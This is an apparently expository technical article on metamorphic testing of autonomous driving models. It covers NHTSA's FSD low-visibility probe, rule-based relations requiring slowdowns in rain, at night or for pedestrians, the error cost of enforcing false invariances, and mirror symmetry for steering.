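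NHTSA's investigation began with four crashes. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary phase on 18 March, lists nine, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla had begun work on an update to the warning system in June 2024. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

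These crashes involve both kinds of perception error. The vehicle ahead was still on the road, so a system that lost it while it was close enough to detect failed to keep its representation of the scene the same. The missing or late warning is the opposite error, because the system's estimate of visibility should have changed and apparently did not. Where glare or dust would have hidden the vehicle from any camera, a warning was the only correct output.

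NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which could be the basis for a recall, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Intensified US Safety Probe Over ‘Full-Self Driving’* (2026). Electrek reports that the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency will assess whether FSD can detect the degradation and alert the driver in time to respond, according to its opening summary (NHTSA, 2026).

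Some of the agency's questions resemble the requirements in the table above. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear, well-lit conditions, and how far in fog, smoke and glare. It asks how long FSD takes to recognise that its view is obscured, whether the car slows down before it hands control to the driver, and why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks whether Tesla's public statements are accurate, including a post that said FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

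NHTSA has asked Tesla for details of every update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false braking or slowing in reduced visibility, along with any trade-offs Tesla observed. Unnecessary slowdowns are a fault, because they annoy the driver and may surprise the car behind, but an update that removes them can also remove necessary ones. A metamorphic test that required the same speed in fog would push developers towards removing both, because it would count any slowdown as a violation.

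The investigation is less informative about ordinary rain because NHTSA limits it to conditions that the car cannot clear, such as fog, glare and airborne dust. NHTSA notes that windscreen wipers may deal with general rain. Even when wipers restore the view, the tyres still have less grip, so the reason to slow down on a wet road is the longer braking distance.

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the letter, and the investigation appears to be still open, with no recall so far. In November, the company began releasing version 15 of FSD. In its announcement, reposted by 纯电星球News (2026) in *特斯拉FSD v15开始推送，安全关键场景处理能力提升25倍*, Tesla promises more natural speed control in bad weather, which presumably means that the car's speed should sometimes change.

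## Relations that require the car to change its behaviour

A tester can use a directional relation to require that a car slow down in the rain. Deng and colleagues built RMT (rule-based metamorphic testing), a framework that supports such relations for any rule of the form "if this changes, then the car should do that". The earlier tools DeepTest and DeepRoad could only require the car's behaviour to stay the same.

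### From a driving rule to an inequality

The tester types a rule in ordinary English, for example that if a pedestrian appears at the roadside, the car should slow down. The software uses the first half of the rule to work out what to change in the picture and whether to add, remove or replace it. It compares each noun with a fixed list of road features, objects, weather and times of day, and accepts a match if a standard measure of word similarity exceeds 0.75. "Person" counts as "pedestrian" because the pair scores 0.89.

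From the second half, it takes the direction of the change and any amount. With v(x) for the speed, as before, "slow down" and "slow down at least 30%" become

$$v(T_{\text{in}}(x)) < v(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{v(x) - v(T_{\text{in}}(x))}{v(x)} \ge 0.30.$$

A rule can also have two steps. The car should slow down when a pedestrian is added ($T_1$) and slow down further when the same pedestrian is added nearer to the car ($T_2$), so $v(T_2(x)) < v(T_1(x)) < v(x)$.

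RMT makes the new images by cutting pedestrians and signs out of other photographs and pasting them at the edge of the road. One generative network redraws the scene without lane lines or with trees in place of buildings, and another turns day into night.

Deng's group wrote seven rules and says that three come directly from driver handbooks, but one of the three differs from its source. The Californian handbook tells drivers to slow down for a yield sign, while the rule in the experiment adds a speed limit sign, which gives a driver no reason to slow down unless the car is above the limit.

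### Seven rules and three networks

The researchers trained three network designs on A2D2, a public set of 41,227 road images with recorded speeds and steering angles. One design, Epoch, came from the Udacity challenge. The other two, VGG16 and ResNet101, are well-known image classifiers that the researchers adapted to output a single number. They trained each design separately to predict speed and steering angle, so the speed and steering results for "Epoch" come from two different networks. They kept 942 images for testing, and RMT made 3,846 test pairs from them. The table gives the share of pairs that violated each rule.

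| Change to the image | Requirement | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a pedestrian at the roadside | Slow down | 55.26% | 8.65% | 12.78% |
| Add a speed limit sign | Slow down | 57.41% | 9.18% | 14.82% |
| Add a pedestrian at the roadside | Slow down by at least 30% | 97.93% | 95.68% | 95.86% |
| Add a pedestrian, then move them closer | Slow down, then slow down more | 71.34% | 34.33% | 22.09% |
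| Remove the lane lines | Keep the same steering | 0% | 15.97% | 0% |
| Replace buildings with trees | Keep the same steering | 1.49% | 42.38% | 0% |
| Turn day into night | Slow down | 93.10% | 28.98% | 23.99% |

Ordinary accuracy figures would not have predicted these differences. The three designs had average steering errors between 2.65 and 2.73 degrees, and their speed errors were also similar.

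### When ignoring the picture looks like robustness

A tester who used only the two same-steering rules would have ranked Epoch far above VGG16. A third same-steering test, in which the researchers added rain, gave a similar result. Epoch violated the relation in 0.2% to 2.1% of cases and VGG16 in 53% to 58%, depending on how the researchers made the rain. But Epoch had the most violations in every test of the slow-down rules.

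A network whose output depended little on the image would produce a pattern like Epoch's. Its steering would hardly change, so it would satisfy the same-steering rules, but it would be unlikely to slow down for a pedestrian. Deng and colleagues suggest that Epoch makes conservative predictions because its architecture is simple.

The night result needs a different explanation. If the speed network had ignored the changes, it would have violated a plain slow-down rule about half the time, because small fluctuations in its output would have gone up about as often as down. The violation rate was roughly that with the pedestrian and the sign, but at night it was 93.1%, which is too high to be chance. Unless its output stayed exactly the same, the network must usually have predicted a higher speed in the dark, so it seems to have responded to the change in the wrong direction.

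VGG16 had the fewest violations for the pedestrian and the sign, but swapping buildings for trees disturbed its steering in 42.38% of cases. Its speed network may have been reacting to anything pasted into the image. The near-identical results for the pedestrian and the sign are consistent with that but do not prove it. None of the seven rules requires the speed to stay the same when something harmless appears, such as a litter bin about the size of the pedestrian. Adding such a rule would help to separate a model that recognises people from one that reacts to any edit. Deng's group recognised part of this problem and gives it as a reason for the rule in which the pedestrian moves closer.

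A network can do reasonably well on both kinds of rule. ResNet101 never violated the two same-steering rules in the table, and it slowed down for about 76% of the night images and 87% of the pedestrians.

More recent models can fail in the way Epoch's steering results suggest. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, on 1,261 questions about driving. Corrupting the images barely affected the scores, but many models also did about as well with completely black images, so their stable scores were not evidence of resilience. They were probably giving the most common answer, such as "going ahead".

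Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, made fog, rain and snow versions of 24 clear scenes and asked six openly available models questions such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. The correct answer sometimes depends on the weather, but the models' answers changed too rarely. Overall accuracy obscured this problem, since the best models scored 76% to 78% on the weather questions. One small model, SmolVLM, scored 66.7% mainly because it tended to answer "no". It was right on 85.8% of the questions whose answer was no and 43.8% of those whose answer was yes. A model with this tendency would do well on a test that required the same answer in fog as in clear weather.

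### Any slowdown, or 30%?

The plain slow-down rule accepts a drop of any size, so a model that predicts 49.9 km/h in place of 50 has passed. Requiring a 30% drop raised VGG16's violations for the roadside pedestrian from 8.65% to 95.68%. Deng and colleagues also tried other minimums:

| Rule and model | Any drop | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, Epoch | 55.26% | 96.80% | 97.93% | 98.68% |
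| Pedestrian, VGG16 | 8.65% | 88.72% | 95.68% | 97.18% |
| Pedestrian, ResNet101 | 12.78% | 88.91% | 95.86% | 96.80% |
| Night, Epoch | 93.10% | 99.15% | 99.36% | 99.58% |
| Night, VGG16 | 28.98% | 68.79% | 92.46% | 95.86% |
| Night, ResNet101 | 23.99% | 26.75% | 62.42% | 78.56% |

(Their own threshold table lists 86.47% for VGG16 with any drop, but that is 460 cases out of 532, and they elsewhere count 46. Somebody probably typed an extra zero.)

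For the pedestrian, most of the rise in violations comes before the minimum slowdown reaches 10%. VGG16 slowed down in 91% of cases but by at least 10% in only 11%, so a minimum of 10% would have given almost the same verdict as one of 30%. The choice matters much more for ResNet101 at night, because it slowed by at least 10% in 73% of cases and by at least half in 21%. Halving the speed just because it is dark would be excessive on many roads, but it passes under all of these rules because none sets an upper limit on the slowdown.

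The same experiment varied the steering allowance, with larger values making the rule more lenient. When buildings were replaced with trees, VGG16's violation rate fell from 67.88% with no allowance to 5.46% with the largest. The researchers label the allowances as percentages, but the "10%" results are identical to those for their standard tolerance of 1.39 degrees, so it is unclear what angles the other percentages represent.

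Deng's group gives no reason for choosing 30% and says users can set it to suit their expectations. Braking distance varies with the square of speed, so slowing by 10% shortens it by 19% and slowing by 30% shortens it by 51%. Whether a driver needs to slow by either amount depends on the car's initial speed and how near the pedestrian is to the road.

### What 64 crowdworkers thought

To find out whether the violations were real faults, Deng and colleagues recruited 64 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers saw 345 pairs of images with VGG16's predictions and rated how reasonable each new prediction was, from 1 to 7, without knowing which ones RMT had flagged. Each task covered 23 pairs, took about 15 minutes and paid 50 cents. The researchers excluded raters with less than a year's driving experience.

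If the flagged predictions were faults, they should have received low ratings. For the rules about pedestrians, the speed limit sign and missing lane lines, the median was 6, well towards the reasonable end of the scale. Ratings were lower only for the night rule and the swapped buildings, with averages of 5 and 4. Across all the rules, the flagged predictions had a higher average rating than the unflagged ones. The researchers nonetheless conclude that raters considered the violations likely errors, which is hard to reconcile with their own scale.

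They attribute the awkward ratings to the sampling. They drew pairs at random without balancing violations and passes, so flagged cases made up only 5.36% of the sample for the pedestrian rules and 6.90% for the lane lines, compared with about a third for the two rules with lower ratings. In a sample of 56 pairs, 5.36% is three cases, which is too few to show whether the rule was right or wrong.

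The sampling figure of 5.36% is also inconsistent with the 30% rule. VGG16 violated that rule in 95.68% of cases, so a random sample judged by it should have consisted almost entirely of violations. The figure is much closer to the 8.65% for the plain slow-down rule, so the researchers seem to have sorted the pedestrian cases by that rule alone. If so, most of the "reasonable" predictions in the sample were slowdowns of less than 10%, and the raters' approval of them, with a median of 6, is modest evidence against requiring 30%.

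The raters also disagreed with each other a good deal. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It averaged 0.37 for whether the prediction was reasonable and 0.48 for whether the image looked real. The researchers treat any value above zero as acceptable, but Krippendorff advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from values below about 0.67.

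### Relations drafted by language models

Seven rules are easy to write by hand, but a national traffic code contains far more. *AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used large language models to turn 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules into relations of the form "given this road, when this changes, then the car should do that". Three models each drafted a version, and a checking step selected the most consistent one. Another model then picked a suitable relation for each driving scene. The system made 46 kinds of change, compared with nine for a set of relations from earlier work.

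Three experts in metamorphic testing reviewed the relations. They chose "agree" or "strongly agree" in 93.3% of their ratings for the German relations and 94.4% for the Californian ones.

An expert objected to a relation that adds a 50 km/h sign and requires the car to slow down, because a car already travelling below 50 km/h has no need to. Liang's group replied that the system is meant to apply the relation only to scenes where the car exceeds the limit. RMT had no such check for its own speed limit sign, because its filters use only the image.

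A simpler test would fix this without comparing two predictions. If the sign shows a limit of 50, the predicted speed on the changed image should not exceed 50, whatever the model predicted for the original. The metamorphic test is useful mainly where nobody can state the right speed, such as when there is a pedestrian or the road is dark.

Liang and colleagues tested six driving models and counted a drop in speed as slowing down only if the new speed fell below a lower bound, which they derived from the spread of the six models' predictions. This excludes trivial drops, but it makes the requirement depend on which models are in the group. Adding one erratic model would widen the spread, and the others would have to slow down further to pass.

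They then asked 15 licensed drivers whether the models' behaviour was reasonable in 118 test pairs. The drivers' judgements matched the relations 66.2% of the time. In 14.8% of judgements the relation flagged behaviour that the driver considered reasonable, and in 19% it passed behaviour that the driver considered unreasonable. Passing every case would have matched the drivers 51.7% of the time, so the relations did only somewhat better. Agreement among the drivers was again only fair, with a kappa (a measure similar to alpha) of 0.25.

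In one disputed case, the system added snow and the car kept its speed. The drivers thought conditions were good enough for that, but the researchers held that a car should in principle slow down in snow. In another, the system added a red light and the car slowed down. This satisfied the relation, but the drivers expected the car to stop.

### Slower in rain, unchanged in snow

Recent lists include both relations that require the car to change its behaviour and relations that require it to keep the same behaviour. Yousefizadeh and colleagues use eleven relations. Five require a lower speed, for example at night, in rain or when a pedestrian steps in front of the car. The other six require unchanged steering while the car avoids an obstacle, and none involves the weather. One of these six requires the same steering after the tester adds more road users, which would be wrong if an added road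 user stood where the car was about to swerve.

The search can combine several changes from the same group. In one example, it added a pedestrian on a crossing and changed clear weather to rain. The relation required only that the car slow down, so a car that braked for the pedestrian but did not respond to the rain would pass.

The study partly avoids deciding how much slowing is enough, because it compares two versions of one driving system, before and after retraining. Suppose the requirement is a drop of r, and the old and new versions slow by $a_{\text{old}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$. If both fall short, the difference between their shortfalls is

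$$\left|(r - a_{\text{old}}) - (r - a_{\text{new}})\right| = \left|a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}}\right|,$$

and r disappears. The comparison can show that an update made the car less cautious, but not whether either version was cautious enough.

Other researchers still require nearly the same output in bad weather. Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used an image generator to add snow to scenes from the Udacity simulator while keeping the direction and angle of the lane. Although the snow hides part of the road, they require the output to stay within a margin of the original. They tested a DAVE-2-type network, which predicts steering, so the requirement is defensible for the same reason as in rain. They also propose a "time-of-day consistency" relation for scenes changed from day to night. For a system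 that chooses its own speed, this relation would contradict RMT's night rule unless the tester limited it to steering. Another proposal treats a stop sign and a red light as equivalent, but a driver may leave a stop sign once the way is clear and must wait for a red light to change.

When violations were used as warnings of a crash, the snow relation flagged 141 of 196 crash cases and 72 of 480 others, so 66% of its warnings were right, compared with a reported 15% for DeepRoad. However, DeepRoad was tested on 3,901 uneventful cases. On that many cases, the snow relation's 15% false alarm rate would have produced about 585 false warnings, and only 19% of its warnings would have been right.

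### Who decides how much is enough

Traffic rules seldom specify how much a car must change its behaviour. The German handbook has a rule to drive more slowly at night but gives no figure, so a tester who requires a 30% reduction in speed adds a number that is not in the law.

Recordings of ordinary drivers could supply a figure, but people vary considerably. *SceneFactory* (2026) cites an analysis of American driving records by Ahmed and Ghasemzadeh, who found that rain raised the probability that a driver slowed down by 23% to 29%. Many drivers evidently did not slow down at all. A relation that requires every car to slow in every rainy scene is therefore stricter than normal driving. That strictness may be right in heavy rain, but is hard to defend for a car already going slowly.

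Another approach is to test driving systems in a simulator where the car's actions affect what it meets next. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) did this with two recent systems, LEAD and SimLingo. Its score multiplies a route's result by 0.8 for each collision in which the car had not decelerated at all during the previous 20 frames. Like RMT's plain rule, this requires only that the car slow down by some amount, however small.

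In one scenario, a child runs across the road on a stormy night. LEAD had the child in view for 1.2 seconds, alternated between braking and accelerating, and hit the child at 20.7 km/h. SimLingo had the child in view for only 0.65 seconds and hit the child at 35.9 km/h. A car travelling at about that speed would have been some 6.5 metres from the child when the child became visible, but it would need nearly 13 metres to stop on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, even if it braked at once. To stop in time, SimLingo needed to be driving more slowly before the child appeared, because of the dark and the rain.

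## What it costs to require an invariance the task does not have

If the safe speed is lower on a wet road than on a dry one, a model that chooses the same speed for both must be wrong on at least one of them by at least half the difference between the two safe speeds.

### The smallest possible error

Let the right answers for two inputs be $y_1$ and $y_2$, a distance d apart, with m halfway between them. If the model gives the same answer c to both, its average squared error is

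$$\frac{(c-y_1)^2 + (c-y_2)^2}{2} = (c-m)^2 + \frac{d^2}{4}.$$

The first term on the right is zero if the model outputs m. The second does not depend on the model, so the average squared error is at least d²/4, regardless of network size or the amount of training data.

An output tolerance ε relaxes this. Suppose the model's two answers may be up to ε apart, and call their errors $e_1$ and $e_2$. The distance between the right answers cannot exceed the sum of the two errors and the gap between the model's answers, so

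$$d \le e_1 + \varepsilon + e_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \max(e_1, e_2) \ge \frac{d-\varepsilon}{2}.$$

If d is no larger than ε, a model can give the right answer to both inputs and still satisfy the relation. This was true of steering in the rain, where the slower driver needed only about 0.4 degrees less at the tyres and Deng's group allowed a difference of 1.39 degrees.

The safe speed, however, is lower on a wet road. In the earlier braking example, the illustrative safe speeds were 25 m/s on the dry road and 18.9 m/s on the wet one, so d is 6.1 m/s. The last column of the table shows how fast the car would still be going on the wet road after 45.5 metres of braking, where it should have stopped.

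| Model | Dry speed (m/s) | Wet speed (m/s) | Larger error (m/s) | Speed after 45.5 m on the wet road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed, halfway between | 21.9 | 21.9 | 3.1 | 40 km/h |
| Speeds may differ by 2 m/s | 22.9 | 20.9 | 2.1 | 33 km/h |
| Same speed, fitted to data that are 90% dry | 24.4 | 24.4 | 5.5 | 56 km/h |
| Same speed, safe in the wet | 18.9 | 18.9 | 6.1 | 0 km/h |

The model in the third row minimises average squared error on roads that are mostly dry. Its average is only 3.4, compared with 9.3 for the halfway model when wet and dry roads are equally common, but its speed on the wet road is more dangerous. The model in the last row is safe but needlessly slow in good weather. All four models satisfy their relations. Squared error is a poor guide to which is safest because it penalises driving too slowly in the dry as much as driving too fast in the wet.

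### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, prove more general bounds of this kind. They study networks whose design forces them to satisfy a relation, but the bounds also apply to any model that would pass an exact test on every input. Their theory distinguishes three cases, which they illustrate with digits turned upside down:

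| Case | Can the changed input occur in the data? | Does the right answer change as the relation requires? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Yes | 0, which is still a 0 |
| Incorrect | Yes | No | 6, which becomes a 9 |
| Extrinsic | No | The data do not show | 4, which becomes no digit at all |

For an input x with probability density p(x) > 0, the relation is extrinsic at x if $p(T_{\text{in}}(x)) = 0$. Otherwise it is correct if $f(T_{\text{in}}(x)) = T_{\text{out}}(f(x))$ and incorrect if the two sides differ.

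The same relation can fall into different cases depending on the input. A relation that requires the same speed in fog may be correct in thin fog and incorrect in thick fog. It is extrinsic if the artificial fog does not look like anything a camera would record.

Wang and colleagues state the bounds by grouping all the inputs that the transformations can turn into one another. An invariant classifier must give the whole group one label, so at best it is right only on the inputs with the most common label. In one of their examples, two inputs in the same group have different labels and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, so the classifier is wrong at least 30% of the time.

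For a numerical output, the average squared error of an invariant model h is at least the variance of the right answers within each group, averaged over the groups:

$$\text{err}(h) \ge \int_F p(Gx)\,\text{Var}_{Gx}[f]\,dx.$$

Here Gx is the group that contains x, p(Gx) is its probability, and F contains one input from each group. Two equally common answers d apart have a variance of d²/4, which is the earlier result. If a share q of cases are wet and the rest are dry, the variance is q(1 − q)d², which gives the 3.4 for the model fitted mostly to dry roads.

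For an equivariance relation, one undoes the required change before taking the variance. Suppose the correct steering angle is 10 degrees to the left on an image and 8 degrees to the right on its mirror image. Undoing the mirroring turns the second angle into 8 degrees to the left, so the two angles differ by d = 2 degrees and the average squared error is at least 1. The variance form holds when the output transformation preserves distances, as a change of sign does.

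The theorems assume transformations that can be undone, which excludes fog, though the argument for two inputs does not need this assumption. Applying them also requires knowing the right answers and how often each input occurs, which Wang's group calls the main limitation. A metamorphic tester usually knows neither, but can still assume a plausible d to estimate the error that requiring the invariance causes. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) aims to extend the bounds to calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

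The experiments mostly agree with the theory. On printed digits, a network that ignored quarter turns and reflections recognised 63% of sixes and 76% of nines, while an ordinary network recognised about 95% of each. The first network's overall accuracy of 92.5% was slightly above the theoretical ceiling of 90%, probably because in some fonts a nine is not quite an upside-down six. In another test, a simulated robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, even when the scene was mirrored. The network's design forced it to reverse those directions in mirrored scenes, and its success rate stayed close to the predicted ceiling.

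The extrinsic case can also reduce performance, although the bounds do not cover it. When the researchers coloured the two sides of the robot's workspace in different shades of grey, mirrored scenes no longer occurred in the data. The mirror-equivariant network still succeeded only 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network, because it had to learn the shades to tell left from right.

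Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, test whether transformed inputs resemble the original data. They transform a random half of a dataset and train a classifier to tell the two halves apart. An accuracy near 50% means that the halves look alike. A tester could train a similar classifier to tell artificial fog from photographs of real fog. Lawrence and colleagues also prove, for a simple linear model, that enforcing an invariance can increase the error even when the right answers are invariant, because it can discard features that help to predict them.

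### Networks that ignored changes that mattered

Experiments on image classifiers had already shown that a model's output can stay the same when the right answer changes. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a network that can run backwards, from its final layer to an image. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, its error rate was 29.5%, similar to that of ordinary networks of the time. Its predictions depended on only 1,000 of the numbers in its final layer. They took those 1,000 numbers from one photograph and the rest from a second, then ran the network backwards. Each resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first.

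These pictures were artificial, so they do not show how often the problem arises in normal use. A second experiment suggests how training can cause it. Jacobsen's group added one pixel to each training image of a handwritten digit, and the pixel's position revealed the digit. The networks made no errors on the training images, but a standard network misread 73.8% of the digits when the pixel was missing. When the clue was a background texture instead, its error rate was 87.8% after the textures were shuffled. A new training objective that encouraged the reversible network to use all the useful information cut its error rate in the pixel test from 57.1% to 34.7%.

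In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested networks deliberately trained to keep the same answer when each pixel changes by up to a fixed amount, also called ε. In metamorphic testing terms, this ε is a range of input changes, not an output tolerance. If the range is too wide, it includes changes that turn one digit into another.

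The researchers generated 100 altered digits automatically for each type of change and made 50 more by hand. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. With changes of up to 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the automatic method succeeded on 37% of the digits and the manual one on 88%.

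One of the networks came with a mathematical proof that its accuracy would be at least 87% under any change of that size, assuming the original label was still right. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

Digits are easy to alter in this way, but later work has supported the main finding. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained a digit network to resist small changes, and its accuracy on handmade label-changing images fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds of image gave 79.0% accuracy on the small changes and 71.0% on the label-changing images, so the conflict can be reduced. They also found that the automatic method from 2020 often assigned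 the wrong labels. Those errors affect anyone who trains on its images, but Tramèr's group had used people's labels to score the networks.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found the same problem in small colour photographs that an attack had changed by at most 8/255 per pixel. Their best network classified 74% of the attacked images correctly, and they predicted that larger networks and more data would raise this only to about 90%. In a small study, people also scored about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer fitted their labels. For those images, the standard benchmark wrongly requires the original label, so it counts a reasonable answer as an error.

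### Telling a false relation from a faulty model

*GenMorph* (2023), which describes a tool for generating relations automatically, defines a false positive as a pair of correct outputs that violates the relation. Testers of driving models usually cannot confirm that both outputs are correct, so they must rely on indirect evidence, such as where the violations occur.

*Bug or not Bug?* tested four relations on a toy calculator. The researchers ran 100 random pairs of digits through its functions and logged which pairs violated each relation. If a relation failed on every pair, they assumed it did not apply to the function. If it failed on only some, they used a data-mining algorithm to look for conditions the failures had in common.

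One relation requires the result to increase when both numbers are multiplied by a constant k greater than 1. For the subtraction a − b, this fails when both numbers are zero and, according to the mined rules, also whenever a is smaller than b. The arithmetic agrees, since k(a − b) is larger than a − b only if a is larger than b. The relation is sound when a is larger than b, so a violation there would point to a bug.

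In *Exploring a Test Data-Driven Method for Selecting and Constraining Metamorphic Relations* (2023), the same team, Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues, then tried six relations on 25 short Python functions. They report that multiplying a list by a positive constant never lowered its sum when the numbers were positive. When they allowed negative numbers, the relation held only 46% of the time, because doubling a list that sums to −3, for instance, lowers the sum to −6. Earlier researchers had marked 35 combinations of function and relation as not always valid, but only five of these failed on every input. Many relations that look false may therefore be worth keeping for a narrower range of inputs.

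This method works because the functions are simple and presumably correct. But it could lead a tester to excuse a bad driving model. A model that never slows down for pedestrians would violate the slow-down rule every time, and the tester would conclude that the rule did not apply. Concentrated violations are also ambiguous. A cluster in thick fog might mean that the right speed changes there, or that the camera can no longer see the road.

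The direction of the violations helps to distinguish these explanations. Suppose a model drives at 25 m/s on a dry road, and a test requires the same speed in fog. A driver at that speed has to slow down when visibility falls below roughly 70 metres. The model violates the relation in 3% of pairs when visibility is above 70 metres and in 90% when it is lower. If the model slows down in the thicker fog, the relation is probably false there, and the tester should limit it to thinner fog. If the model speeds up, the relation is still false, but the model's answer is also wrong.

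Comparing several models also helps show whether the model or the rule is wrong. In the tests by Deng's group, VGG16 often violated the same-steering rule when trees replaced buildings and ResNet101 never did, which suggests a fault in VGG16. All three networks almost always violated the 30% slow-down rule, so that rule may be wrong. But the networks learned from the same recordings and could share a fault, so the tester still needs outside evidence, such as how much careful drivers slow down in similar scenes.

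Invalid inputs, such as badly drawn fog, can also cause violations. *MR-Scout* (2023) describes a tool that extracts metamorphic relations from existing software tests and relies on developer-written checks to reject invalid inputs. Without those checks, the tool cannot distinguish false alarms from real bugs.

A tester who narrows a relation after seeing the results may remove every condition in which the model fails, and the model will then pass whatever is left. The tester should therefore justify the new limit with a reason that does not depend on the model, such as stopping distance in fog, and check it on new images.

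## Mirrored images, negated steering and the side of the road

The mirror relation requires a model to reverse its steering angle when the tester mirrors the image. Writing M for the mirroring, it is

$$f(M(x)) = -f(x).$$

The rule that mirroring an image should negate the steering angle has a firmer basis than the weather relations, because it follows from the geometry of the car and the road under a few assumptions. Some of those assumptions fail on ordinary roads, mostly because traffic keeps to one side.

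### From a symmetrical car to a negated angle

Take a car whose left and right halves are identical, driving slowly along an empty road. Let y be its distance to the right of the road's centre line and ψ the angle by which it points to the right of the road's direction. Let κ be the curvature of the road (one divided by the radius, positive for a right-hand bend) and δ the road-wheel angle, positive to the right. For small angles, a car with speed v and wheelbase l moves according to

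$$\frac{dy}{dt} = v\psi, \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = v\left(\frac{\delta}{l} - \kappa\right).$$

If y, ψ, κ and δ all change sign, both sides of each equation change sign too, so the equations still hold. If a series of steering angles takes the car round a right-hand bend, the negated series therefore takes it round the mirror image of that bend, at the same distance from the centre line but on the opposite side.

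*SceneChecker* (2020), a tool for verifying vehicle manoeuvres, relies on a general condition of this kind. If F gives the rate of change of the car's state z on a stretch of route s, then a change γ of the state and a matching change ρ of the route are a symmetry when

$$\frac{\partial \gamma}{\partial z}\,F(z, s) = F(\gamma(z), \rho(s)).$$

Its examples are moving and rotating the road, neither of which should change how a car drives. Reversing left and right meets the same condition for the car above.

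So far this shows only that if an angle is safe in one scene, its negative is safe in the mirrored scene. Several angles may be safe on the same bend, and f must return one of them, so the choice must be symmetrical as well. Drivers who hold the middle of the road or cut to the inside of every bend choose symmetrically, but a driver who always hugs the right-hand edge does not.

The last assumption concerns the camera. If it sits on the car's centre line and points straight ahead, flipping its image gives the view it would have in a mirrored world. *MirrorDuo* (2026), which mirrors demonstrations to train robots, describes what happens to a movement in that world. It multiplies the matrix for a position and orientation on both sides by E, a matrix that reverses the left-right axis. For a turn of θ to the right, seen from above, this gives

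$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&\sin\theta\\-\sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\\sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix},$$

which is a turn of θ to the left. Forward movement does not change. A system that outputs both a steering angle and a speed should therefore negate the first and keep the second. For a network with a memory, such as Chauffeur, the tester has to flip every frame, since flipping only one would make the road appear to jump.

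### Flipping frames to train the network

Developers often use the relation in training, before anyone tests it. In *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning*, Samak, Samak and Kandhasamy (2020) trained small steering networks in a modified version of Udacity's simulator. A car that laps a circuit in one direction turns mostly one way, and a network trained on the recordings may learn to favour that side. For two of their three courses, the researchers flipped each frame from the central camera with a probability of one half, and negated the steering angle whenever they flipped the frame. The training data then contained nearly as many left turns as right turns.

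The researchers did not flip frames from the side cameras. A frame from a camera at the left edge of the car shows the road as it would look if the car had drifted left. They treat such a frame as a central-camera frame and add a correction to the steering angle, so the network learns to steer back. With cameras 0.95 metres from the centre and 10 metres in which to recover, their formula gives a correction of about 5.4 degrees on a straight road. A flipped left-camera frame looks like a view from the right edge of the car and needs a correction to the left. If the software still treats it as a left-camera frame, it adds 5.4 degrees to the right, and the label is wrong by almost 11 degrees.

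Leaving these frames out is the cautious solution, but their own formulas also make it possible to include them. The corrections for the left and right cameras swap when the steering angle changes sign, so a developer can add the correction first, then flip the frame and negate the whole corrected angle.

Mirroring is simplest when the input contains no road. *Cross-Vehicle Transferability of Lateral Velocity Estimation on Production Vehicles* (Schäfke, Ehlers and colleagues, November 2026) uses mirrored recordings to train a network that estimates how fast a car is sliding sideways. Stability control needs this speed, but the sensors in production cars cannot measure it. The network estimates it from signals such as acceleration, steering angle and yaw rate, which is how fast the car is rotating. Mirroring a recording negates the sideways acceleration, the yaw rate, the steering angle and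 the sideways speed that the network should predict. It also swaps the left and right wheel speeds where the network receives them separately, and leaves forward acceleration unchanged.

The researchers had 22 minutes of driving in a compact car, and 56% of the cornering data came from right turns. Mirroring batches of training data with a probability of 0.4 reduced that share to about 51%. It also cut the network's error by 11% on an SUV and 8% on a van, neither of which was in the training data. The gain on the van is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the probability of 0.4 using the same van recordings. The error on the SUV was still several times the error on the compact car, so vehicles that share this symmetry are not interchangeable.

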